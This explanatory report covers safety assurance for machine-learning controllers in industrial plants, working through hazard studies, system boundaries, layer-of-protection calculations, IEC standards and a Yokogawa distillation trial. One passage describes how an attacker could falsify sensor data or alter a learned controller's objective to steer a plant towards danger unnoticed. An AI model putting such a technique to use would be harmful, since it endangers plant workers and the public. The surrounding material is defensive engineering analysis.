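# Hazard and boundary analysis as evidence for safety assurance of AI in operational technology

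## Industrial control and the parts of an assurance case

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, including those in refineries, power stations, water works, railways and the heating systems of most large buildings. Engineers have used statistical models in such plants for many years. Plants now also use machine learning, where software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and in some plants it operates the valves. A company that installs machine learning has to show that the plant stays safe. It usually does this with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

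The rest of that argument depends on two documents. The hazard analysis is a systematic search for what could go wrong, along with the causes, consequences and safeguards. The system boundary states what the argument covers and what it treats as surroundings. Engineers disagree about how much either document must show when part of the plant is learned rather than programmed. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a plant works.

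### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command and changes the process, which affects the next measurement. Loops can be nested. For example, a loop that holds a temperature may adjust the setpoint of another loop that holds a coolant flow. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, and the work is often too fast or too monotonous for a person to do reliably.

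The rest of this report uses an invented plant as its example. An exothermic reactor, a vessel whose reaction gives off heat, runs at 150 °C. Feed flows in and coolant carries the heat away. If the coolant removes heat too slowly, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. This is called a runaway. An alarm sounds in the control room at 165 °C, and an automatic trip shuts off the feed at 180 °C. If the pressure still climbs too high, a relief valve vents the vessel. A learned controller directly operates the valves that set the coolant flow and the feed rate.

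Supervisory systems sit above the control loops. A distributed control system coordinates the controllers on one site. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does the same for equipment spread across a pipeline or power grid. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and controller settings.

The safety instrumented system stands to one side of all this. It has sensors, logic and valves of its own, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. The trip at 180 °C is an example. NIST describes such systems as often independent of normal control, so that a failure of the one does not disable the other. In older plants no cable joined them. Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, distinguish four arrangements now in use:

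- air-gapped, with no connection at all;
- interfaced, with separate networks and a data link between the two controllers;
- integrated, with separate logic on a shared network;
- common, where one logic unit does both jobs.

They report that air-gapped and interfaced designs are becoming less common because plant operators want to share data between systems, and equipment from different vendors often cannot communicate. Plants described as having a separate safety system can therefore be quite different.

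Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks devices by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives established and potential AI uses for each level of the model.

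| Level | Equipment | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | A source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision, including operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
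| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents for office workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

Many plants place a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4 to inspect all traffic passing between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot directly reach a controller at Level 1.

Sources assign the same systems to different levels. CISA places distributed control systems at Level 2 and production management software at Level 3, while Srinivasan and Karimi place them at Levels 1 and 4, respectively. Stating only that "the AI runs at Level 2" in an assurance case is therefore not enough to identify where the AI is.

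### What the AI can change

What the AI's output can change matters more for safety than the level does. An advisory system writes to a screen or a report. For example, it shows that coolant flow looks low, and a person decides what to do. A system with authority over setpoints writes a target, such as a higher coolant flow, and an ordinary controller works toward it, so any limits built into that controller still apply. A system with direct authority computes the valve position itself. The learned controller on the reactor has direct authority over two valves.

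CISA makes a coarser distinction, between passive AI and active AI that directly influences control. It advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The best available count of how often AI has real control in industry is British, and it is rough. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists 247 uses across 14 sectors, gathered for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Some came from HSE staff and the rest from an anonymous survey, distributed mainly over LinkedIn between August and November 2024. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0% of the uses, health and safety management 25.9%,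 the monitoring of workers and workplaces 16.2% and maintenance 3.6%. The remaining third fitted no category.

The 21.0% comes to about 52 uses, but "control of plant or equipment" covers driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts and data analytics as well as chemical processes. Most of the uses were in construction, transport and manufacturing. Respondents were self-selected, and their answers were sorted by a text classifier that was right about 84% of the time. The survey shows that AI with some control over machinery was in use by 2024, but it cannot be used to estimate how common this was. Some respondents also used generative AI to help produce their hazard studies, so a hazard study of one AI system may be partly written by another.

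Newer products go further than the uses that CISA listed for Level 1. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa released a version of its CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026 that includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a standard function. The function computes commands inside the field controller, which gives it direct authority over the process, and it appears on the operator's screen like a conventional loop. In early 2022, the technique ran two valves of a butadiene distillation column in Yokkaichi for 35 days. The plant officially adopted it in 2023, and needed 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than under manual control. The steam figure measures efficiency, though, and 35 days of uneventful operation provide little evidence about rare accidents.

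The same release contains a software sensor that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate can be shown on a screen as advice or fed into a control loop that moves valves, without any change to the model.

Other vendors have announced products at both ends of the range. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* covers the September 2026 launch of AI agents that advise staff by detecting anomalies and helping to trace them. Both articles are launch notices, which are weak evidence of what plants actually run.

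### One row of a hazard study

The analysis uses four terms. A hazard is a state of the plant that can lead to harm, such as a reactor above its safe temperature. A cause is anything that produces that state. A consequence is the harm that may follow. A safeguard is anything that prevents the hazard or limits the harm.

Sources define "hazard" differently, which causes confusion. NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a government manual from New South Wales, Australia, defines a hazard as a deviation from the design intention that could cause loss. Low coolant flow is a hazard under that definition, but under the one used here it is a cause, and the hazard is the overheated vessel. Two teams using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the same reactor and still list different numbers of hazards.

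The manual covers the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a standard method in the process industries. An experienced chair who is independent of the plant leads a team of about five to eight people through the engineering drawings, one pipe or vessel at a time. The team applies a short list of guide words to each item: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. They combine each word with a quantity such as flow or temperature to get a deviation to discuss.

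For one row of the study on the example reactor, the team might select the coolant line. The process designer explains that the line is intended to remove enough heat to hold the vessel at 150 °C. The chair reads out "less", and the deviation is less coolant flow than the reaction needs.

The team then identifies the causes. The coolant pump may fail, the valve may stick, or the learned controller may command too little flow. The team should also ask why the controller would do this. A temperature sensor may read low, so that the controller computes a command suited to a cooler vessel, or the feed may have a composition that was absent from the training data.

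The team then follows the deviation to its consequence, assuming nothing intervenes. The temperature climbs, the reaction runs away and the vessel may burst. They then list the safeguards, which are the alarm at 165 °C with an operator to answer it, the trip at 180 °C, and the relief valve, and check them against each cause. If the pump fails, all three are available. If the sensor reads low and both the alarm and the trip rely on it, neither will act in time, leaving only the relief valve.

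The row ends with an action and the name of the person responsible for it. Here the action is to give the trip its own sensor, and the instrument engineer is responsible. The NSW Department of Planning's worked example, an invented kerosene refinery, has a similar row in which a fault in the level controller floods part of a distillation column, and the team asks for a high-level alarm independent of that controller. Deciding whether the safeguards are enough together requires a separate calculation of how often each one fails.

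Several practical points in the manual matter more for learned controllers. The study depends on complete, up-to-date drawings. The team should record existing safeguards even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one out of ignorance. The team should also study start-up and shutdown as well as normal running. Programmable systems have their own ways of failing, such as a single faulty input card disabling several control and information channels at once. The manual therefore suggests an additional computer HAZOP for complex control systems. Under the manual's guidance, the plant's HAZOP is incomplete until the team has reviewed its programmable systems by that method or an equivalent.

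The kerosene study lists "flow controller fault" as the cause of one deviation. That phrase is probably adequate for a conventional controller, but a learned controller can issue a dangerous command while every component works as designed. A team that writes only "controller fault" may never discuss that case. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an alternative method, analysts look for unsafe control actions and why they might occur, including when no component has failed.

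### Drawing the boundary

A boundary for an AI component has to specify the equipment covered, what the AI may write to, the network connections, the operating domain, and the people and suppliers included. CISA's guidance touches on each of these, though it does not set them out as a list.

The equipment comes first because the hazard study needs drawings. For the reactor, it would include the vessel, the feed and coolant lines with their pumps and valves, the sensors, the learned controller and the computer it runs on. If the cooling tower that serves the whole site is left outside the boundary, the boundary description has to include the assumptions about it that the argument relies on, such as coolant arriving below a certain temperature.

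The document should specify write access point by point. The learned controller may move the coolant valve and the feed valve, but it may not change the alarm setting, the trip threshold or the trip logic. The document should also identify what enforces these limits, because "may not" could mean that a rule forbids the change or that the change is physically impossible. An AI that reads the trip's temperature signal over a one-way link cannot write to the trip over that link, whereas sharing an engineering workstation with the trip may give an AI a way to change it, even if nobody intends that.

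Network connections include every path by which data or software can cross the boundary. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access back in. This works for a maintenance forecaster but not for the reactor's controller, whose commands have to reach the valves. For the controller, the document must list the inward path and whatever limits it. Some OT devices with built-in AI also need an internet connection to function, which is easy to overlook when the device arrives as a replacement part.

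The operating domain is the set of plant conditions under which the AI is claimed to behave acceptably. For the reactor, it might include steady production near 150 °C with the usual feed but exclude start-up, shutdown and cleaning. The domain differs from the safe operating limits, which are the temperature or pressure values that the process must not cross. A reactor at 150 °C with an unfamiliar feed is within its temperature limit but outside the domain. The boundary definition must also cover what happens when the plant leaves the domain. CISA asks for thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

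The length of CISA's advice on people and suppliers suggests that they are the part most often left vague. CISA advises plant owners to agree on responsibilities with the AI maker, the control equipment supplier and any integrator. It also advises them to find out where a supplier hosts its models, require notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice, and keep control over switching AI features off. On the reactor, the operator who answers the 165 °C alarm is inside the boundary because the argument depends on that person. The supplier's engineer who retrains the model is also inside it, wherever they work.

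### A small assurance case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry of 1965. They write about safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and use the older engineering practice to criticise newer work. The definition they cite ties a safety case's argument to a specific use of the system in a specific setting. They write that risk management always begins with scoping the system and identifying its hazards.

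For the reactor, a much-shortened case could look like this:

- **Main claim:** the reactor is acceptably safe with the learned controller setting coolant flow and feed rate.
  - Context: the boundary described above, and the list of hazards from the HAZOP.
  - Claim: the hazard "reactor above its safe temperature" is under control.
    - The controller rarely lets the vessel reach 165 °C. Evidence: simulator tests and a supervised trial.
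    - An operator has time to respond between 165 °C and 180 °C. Evidence: a heating-rate calculation and records of drills.
    - The trip shuts off the feed at 180 °C. Evidence: test records for the sensor, logic and valve.
    - The relief valve can pass the flow from a runaway. Evidence: a sizing calculation.
  - Claim: the hazard "vessel overfilled" is under control, with its own claims and evidence.

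The boundary supplies the context, each hazard becomes a claim, and the tests and calculations provide the evidence. Many safety engineers draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues stress that evidence is only data or results, and that an argument has to connect it to the claim. A record that the feed valve closed in four seconds supports the claim about the trip only if the argument explains why four seconds is fast enough. Without such reasons, a case becomes what the field calls paper safety, a document that approves what people had already decided.

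Now suppose that the hazard list has a gap. The reactor runs too cold for an hour. The reaction slows while feed keeps arriving, so unreacted material builds up in the vessel. When the temperature recovers, all of it reacts at once. The alarm sounds at 165 °C and the trip shuts off the feed at 180 °C, as they did in testing, but this makes little difference because the material driving the runaway is already in the vessel. The relief valve is too small because its designer assumed the vessel would contain little unreacted feed. All the evidence in the assurance case is still accurate, but none of it concerns this accident.

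Applying the guide word "less" to temperature would have raised the question of what happens when the reactor runs cold. However, teams choose their guide words, and the NSW Department of Planning notes that this choice strongly influences what a study finds. Its kerosene example lists only "high" for temperature, which may be reasonable for that plant, but a team that used the same list for the reactor would not have considered low temperature.

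A wrong boundary causes the same problem in a different way. For example, the document may describe the learned controller as fixed software when the supplier can send a retrained model over a maintenance connection that nobody listed. After the first update, the plant runs a controller that none of the tests in the case covered. The simulator tests and the supervised trial are still accurate records of the old model, so a reader who checks the evidence line by line will find nothing wrong.

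## The case for keeping AI outside the protective layers

Some process safety engineers would rely on AI as little as possible, so that retraining a model doesn't undermine the assurance case. They would let AI run the process but never serve as one of the protective layers, which are safeguards, such as an automatic trip or a relief valve, that can each stop an accident without help from the others. If these layers work whatever the learned controller does, the assurance case doesn't have to explain the controller's decisions, such as why it opened a valve.

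The argument then rests on the system boundary, and its central claim is that the controller cannot weaken the alarm, the trip or the relief valve. An inspector can check most of this without looking inside the model, by tracing cables, reading access permissions and finding out which valve the trip closes.

### Authority over the process

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that risk depends on what an AI has the authority to change, and that capability alone does not create it. An AI that understands how a reactor works is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can move the reactor's valves may be.

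Process safety starts by assuming that operators, controllers, software and sensors will all be wrong at some point. The reactor responds to heat and pressure the same way whatever the source of the error. A trip that shuts off the feed at 180 °C should therefore work as well against a bad command from a learned controller as against a stuck valve. Koelemij thinks better training and monitoring of AI are useful but do not settle what happens when the AI is wrong anyway.

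He also considers deliberate attacks. Someone who can falsify the sensor readings or alter the AI's objective could move the plant towards danger in small steps that each look reasonable, while the controller appears to be working normally. A protective layer with its own sensor and fixed logic does not depend on the corrupted data, so it can still act.

Koelemij concludes from this that AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but may not change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. He requires the protective layers to be deterministic and independently validated. His argument rests on engineering principle, and the article offers no accident statistics. He also asks plants to limit and monitor the AI's authority over ordinary control, to let people override it, and to reassess it periodically, because operating conditions and model versions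 change.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

Much of the support for this view comes from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. The rules described here come from the second editions, published in 2010 and 2016 respectively. The IEC amended the main part of IEC 61511 in 2017 and has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, so the wording on AI in particular may change.

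Both standards distinguish the ordinary control system from the safety instrumented system. Under IEC 61511, if a plant's control system is not built to the safety standard, it must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions. The two systems may share some devices, but if the failure of a shared device could both upset the process and disable the trip, the plant has to show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. The example reactor had this problem when one temperature sensor served the controller, the alarm and the trip.

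The standards also limit how much credit an ordinary control system can receive. It can count as a safeguard for a risk reduction of at most 10, which means it must be assumed to fail at least one in ten times when it has to act. When the control system is a possible cause of an upset, its assumed rate of dangerous failures cannot be lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 a year. If the control system caused the upset, the plant can claim at most one further safeguard within that system, and only if the original failure would not disable that safeguard.

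These limits suit a learned controller well because they apply however good the controller is, so a plant gains nothing in the calculation by arguing that its model is exceptionally reliable. But the limits do not establish that the model meets the minimum reliability. The plant still needs a reason to believe that its controller causes dangerous upsets no more often than the figure used in the calculation.

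IEC 61508 restricts AI less than people often suggest. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each level ten times stricter than the one below. In its table of software design techniques, the 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry concerns the use of AI to correct faults, and a developer can still use a "not recommended" technique by documenting a reason that the assessor accepts. A plant that wants to keep AI out of a SIL 1 trip therefore has to argue from independence and from how hard the AI would be to verify, rather than from this table.

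### How good the trip has to be

Engineers decide how reliable a trip must be with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The analysis takes one accident scenario from the hazard study, estimates how often it starts, and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the simplest form, with one initiating event:

$$w_{HE} = w_{IE} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

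Here $w_{IE}$ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, $w_{HE}$ is the yearly frequency of the hazardous event, and each $p$ is a safeguard's probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the safeguard has to act.

For the reactor, suppose that upsets large enough to reach the 165 °C alarm occur 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, and the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred. Leaving the trip out for now, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

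$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 10,000 years. The company's target is 4 in a million per year, which is 25 times lower. The trip has to make up that difference, so it needs a risk reduction factor of 25. This factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand, so the trip may fail on at most 4% of demands. SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, so the trip is a SIL 1 function.

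| Event | Chance that the safeguard fails | Frequency per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset reaches 165 °C | – | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator fails to stop it, trip has to act | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Trip fails, relief valve has to act | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
| Relief valve fails, vessel bursts | 0.01 | 0.000004 | 250,000 years |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the event that started the sequence. If they do not, Jahanian recommends other methods such as fault tree analysis, which can represent shared causes of failure.

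Engineers prefer to rely on the trip for safety partly because its reliability is easier to demonstrate. Suppose a company wanted to show from operating experience alone that its learned controller would burst the vessel no more than 4 times in a million years. At a constant accident rate, it would need about 750,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident. Showing that a trip fails on no more than 4% of demands takes about 75 realistic tests without a failure. Simulation can shorten the testing of the controller, but the result then depends on whether the simulator includes the rare conditions that cause accidents.

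### What the calculation assumes about the AI

The formula contains no term for the AI, yet the result depends on the AI in several ways. For the factor of 25 to be right, all of the following have to be true:

- The vessel reaches 165 °C no more than once in ten years. This covers upsets from every cause, including pump failures and sticking valves. If the learned controller counts for the minimum of 0.088 a year, all the other causes together have only about 0.012 left.
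- The rate does not rise after the supplier retrains the model, or as the feed and equipment change.
- The controller does not heat the vessel faster than the designers expected. The operator needs time to respond between 165 °C and 180 °C, and the trip needs time to close its valve.
- The vessel's contents stay within the relief valve's design. A controller that lets unreacted feed build up in a cold reactor breaks this assumption without any component failing.
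- Shutting off the feed is the right response to every dangerous state that the controller can produce.
- The controller cannot change the alarm or the trip, and a fault in a shared part cannot disable them while it causes an upset. Because the controller operates a feed valve, the trip needs a separate shut-off valve.
- The operator still responds to nine alarms in ten. Frequent false alarms could lower that figure, as could years of smooth automatic control that leave the operator out of practice.
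- The controller is no more likely to go wrong while a safeguard is out of service. Maintenance is a concern here, since it can create conditions that the model has never met while technicians have the trip switched off for testing.
- No AI elsewhere in the plant postpones the tests that keep the trip and the relief valve reliable.

If any of these assumptions is false, someone has to redo the calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, slides for an industry group called the 61508 Association, Wiggins and Hume raise this problem for models that keep learning in service. In their example, an AI on a pipeline adapts to gradual changes in flow, pressure and temperature. The safety system may then have to act more often or more quickly than before, so the assumptions behind it are valid only for a limited time. Wiggins and Hume also ask whether the AI could pass problems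 to the safety system too quickly or too often for it to cope.

Blocking the controller's access to the trip therefore addresses only part of the list. Much of the rest concerns how often the controller misbehaves and how severe the resulting upsets are. Confirming the first item alone at 95% confidence would take about 30 years of operation without an upset. That is far less than 750,000 years, but still longer than a plant can wait before installing a controller.

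The phrase "whatever the AI does" is therefore too strong. The assurance case needs evidence about the model's effects on the plant, though not an explanation of how the model reaches its decisions.

### The cyber agencies' guidance of December 2025

The CISA guidance supports much of this view but does not include Koelemij's rule. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and a language model can give operators plausible but false information.

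It is unclear how far the warning extends beyond language models, because the phrase "AI such as LLMs" could include other learned systems. Yet the guidance also lists keeping equipment in a known safe state among the tasks that small pre-trained models perform in local controllers. It also suggests that software safety thresholds may shift from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection as plants gain experience. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include conventional ladder logic, the rule-based programming found in many industrial controllers, and some safety instrumented systems. A rule keeping AI out of the protective layers therefore has to specify *learned* AI, or it would also exclude the conventional logic that performs the trip.

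The agencies are clearer about procedures. They say that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states, and that plants should incorporate these into their existing functional safety and incident response processes, including deciding how to bypass or replace the AI. The reactor's learned controller, for example, might freeze and hold its last valve positions, or keep computing commands from readings that are several minutes old. The hazard study should have a row for each failure, and the operators need instructions for taking over.

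The guidance suggests reverting to non-AI control when, among other triggers, the AI's output falls below a required standard of performance or safety. It gives no numbers, which would differ from plant to plant. The reactor, for example, might switch to a conventional temperature loop at 158 °C, well before the alarm. Under the separation view, that switch belongs in ordinary fixed logic, because the plant would be relying on the learned controller for protection if the controller had to detect its own failure before handing over.

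The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. It notes that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. For now, plants therefore still depend on the older functional safety standards, which favours keeping AI out of the protective layers.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

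In an early example of this arrangement, Yokogawa's reinforcement learning system controlled a distillation column in 2022. The column was at a plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to the Japanese company JSR and passed to ENEOS Materials later that year. Conventional automation had never controlled two of the column's valves adequately, partly because changes in the weather disturbed the process, so operators set them by hand.

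Yokogawa (2022) describes a project of about 18 months in which the AI gained authority in stages. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then checked the controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. During this stage, the operators typed the AI's suggested valve settings into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated interview with plant staff.

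The AI took direct control only after that, for 840 hours. The plant kept its existing safety functions, including interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The two companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. During the trial, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff later said they had not been worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation.

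For these two valves, however, normal operation had meant that operators set them by hand. The plant's fallback therefore depends on operators still being able to do a difficult job that the AI now does every day. CISA warns that relying on AI in this way can erode manual skills, and operators get less practice the longer the AI runs well.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of control with no problems observed, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. This evidence is encouraging but statistically weak. If no dangerous upset occurs in 35 days, the true rate could still be as high as about 31 a year at 95% confidence. After a full year without one, it could still be as high as about 3 a year, compared with 0.1 a year in the reactor's calculation. The companies' accounts also omit the figures that matter most for a safety argument,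 such as how often the interlocks acted or how often operators switched the AI off. The trial shows that a plant can add learned control while keeping its existing safety functions, but it does not show how much the plant relied on those functions during the trial.

The accounts also differ on which model was running. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to the interview, a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. An assurance case would have to establish which version was running, because results from one version may not apply to the next.

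Yokogawa has since extended the technique to a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company again began with a simulator, introduced the system in three phases, and connected it to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. The initial results, like the steam savings in Yokkaichi, were efficiency gains: the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity.

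The AI has also moved closer to the equipment. The 2022 trial used a separate software package to exchange data with the control system, which suggests that the model ran on another computer. According to Le Fil IA, the newest CENTUM version runs the AI inside the field controller. This does not make the AI part of the safety instrumented system, but a plant can no longer cite a separate machine and a single data link as its boundary. If control and safety share hardware, the plant also has to show that the AI function cannot interfere with the trip.

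### The safety benefits of AI

Critics object that keeping AI out of the protective layers gives up some of the safety it could provide. The reactor's trip activates only when one measurement crosses one threshold. A learned model could combine the feed rate, the coolant temperature and the speed of the reaction, and might detect unreacted material building up in a cold vessel long before the temperature rose. Yokogawa also says that automating the two valves in Yokkaichi helped prevent human error and reduced stress among operators. It gives no accident figures, but the claim is plausible. If AI can prevent accidents that fixed thresholds miss, excluding it from protection could lead to deaths.

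Those who favour separation reply that a plant can have most of these benefits without relying on them. Koelemij has little doubt that AI can improve industrial performance, and accepts it for advice and optimisation. The learned controller can close its own feed valve as soon as it detects a build-up, and a second model can warn the operator. If these measures work, the trip is needed less often, and it remains in place if they fail. But the plant may not use the AI's good record to justify a weaker trip. A controller should not be the final safeguard against its own errors, because a model that misjudges the state of the reactor is likely to repeat the mistake when deciding whether to shut the reactor down.

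Engineers can also turn what the AI finds into conventional safeguards. Once they know that feed can accumulate in a cold reactor, they can install a fixed rule that stops the feed below a certain temperature. They could also reduce the amount of material in the vessel, which fits the preference in process safety for removing a hazard over controlling it.

This reply is persuasive for the example reactor because the only addition it requires is a SIL 1 trip, the least demanding grade. It leaves a gap when the AI detects a hazard that nobody anticipated, since engineers cannot have written a fixed rule for it. Even then, the AI can act through the valves it already controls.

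The reply is weaker where no simple measurement can detect the danger. The British survey by Chambers and colleagues included driverless quarry vehicles, which may have to recognise a person in dust or poor light. Fences and speed limits reduce the risk, but if people and vehicles share the site, there may be no single measurement, like temperature, to check against a fixed threshold. The site then has to do without the automation or rely on a learned system for part of the protection. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats the latter as a serious option.

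## The case for setting safety requirements on the AI itself

Some safety engineers think a site can responsibly trust a learned system with part of its protection if it treats the AI much as it would treat a trip. The site would work out how the AI could cause each hazard or fail to stop it, write down what the AI must do and how often it may fail, and collect evidence that it meets those requirements. If the AI meets them, the site can rely on it for part of the safety claim.

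The best argument for setting safety requirements on the AI itself is that the separation view already depends on such requirements, such as the limit on how often the learned controller may let the vessel reach 165 °C. A plant that has to set and check these requirements anyway could use the same methods for a learned safeguard, which could protect against dangers that fixed thresholds miss.

Conventional standards give limited help with this. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), points out that developers build AI with techniques very different from those the standards recommend, so they will need alternative safety arguments.

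The trip cannot deal with a build-up of unreacted feed. A fixed rule that stops the feed to a cold reactor prevents some build-ups, but feed can also build up at the normal 150 °C if an impurity slows the reaction, and the temperature alone would not reveal this. Suppose the plant installs a second learned model, the build-up detector, which is separate from the controller. It estimates the amount of unreacted feed from the flows, temperatures and cooling load, and closes a shut-off valve when there is too much. This is its only job, and it stops learning before the plant installs it.

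### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international text on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known by its number, TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without making any of them compulsory. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical text. TR 5469 deals with three uses of AI:

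- AI inside a safety function, such as the build-up detector;
- AI that runs equipment while conventional safety functions keep it safe, such as the reactor's learned controller;
- AI that helps engineers design or develop a safety function, such as a model that drafts the logic of the trip.

A finer scale of usage levels then sorts AI by how directly it can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
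|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, able to make decisions automatically | The build-up detector |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model that drafts the trip logic |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model that helps design a diagnostic display |
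| C | Outside the safety functions, but can affect them indirectly | The learned controller |
| D | Outside the safety functions and unable to affect them | A model that forecasts sales from exported data |

TR 5469 also sorts AI by technology class. Developers can build and review Class I AI under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they can use additional methods, such as extra verification, to cover what those standards don't. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is Class II or III.

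Class II AI at every level from A1 to C needs its own set of requirements and may learn only during development. A model may keep learning in service only at Level D. The learned controller is at Level C, for which TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a controller does when it moves the feed valve. This matters for the separation view, because keeping the AI out of the trip does not remove the need for requirements on the AI. It is difficult to judge whether the additional methods are good enough to put a particular neural network in Class II, and the classification table, which TR 5469 offers only as an example, cannot settle that.

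Experts in AI and functional safety are jointly writing the successor to TR 5469, a series of technical specifications called ISO/IEC TS 22440. The standards bodies registered its three parts in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* sets requirements, Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's notice of its project to adopt Part 1, describes the document as a companion to existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and could still change at that stage. The move from a report to a specification matters to plants because it would give assessors requirements to check against, whereas TR 5469 gives them only options.

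### New guide words for the hazard study

Requirements on the AI can only be as good as the hazard study behind them, and a conventional HAZOP may record nothing more specific than "controller fault". *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes keeping the familiar HAZOP worksheet and adding guide words for the ways learned systems go wrong, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works in HSE's science division, but the proposal is not HSE policy. The paper's example is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. One row of the worksheet for this vehicle reads:

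| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | Navigation |
| Parameter | Sensor input |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation |
| Deviation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Causes | Glare; drift in the sensor's calibration |
| Consequences | Collision with a structure or a person; production stops |
| Existing safeguards | Remote override by a person; emergency stop buttons |
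| Action | Check sensor data in real time; test in all likely environments |

The same guide word applies to the build-up detector. An impurity slows the reaction, so the coolant has less heat to remove. The model wrongly infers a low feed rate from the low cooling load and reports a nearly empty vessel while the feed builds up.

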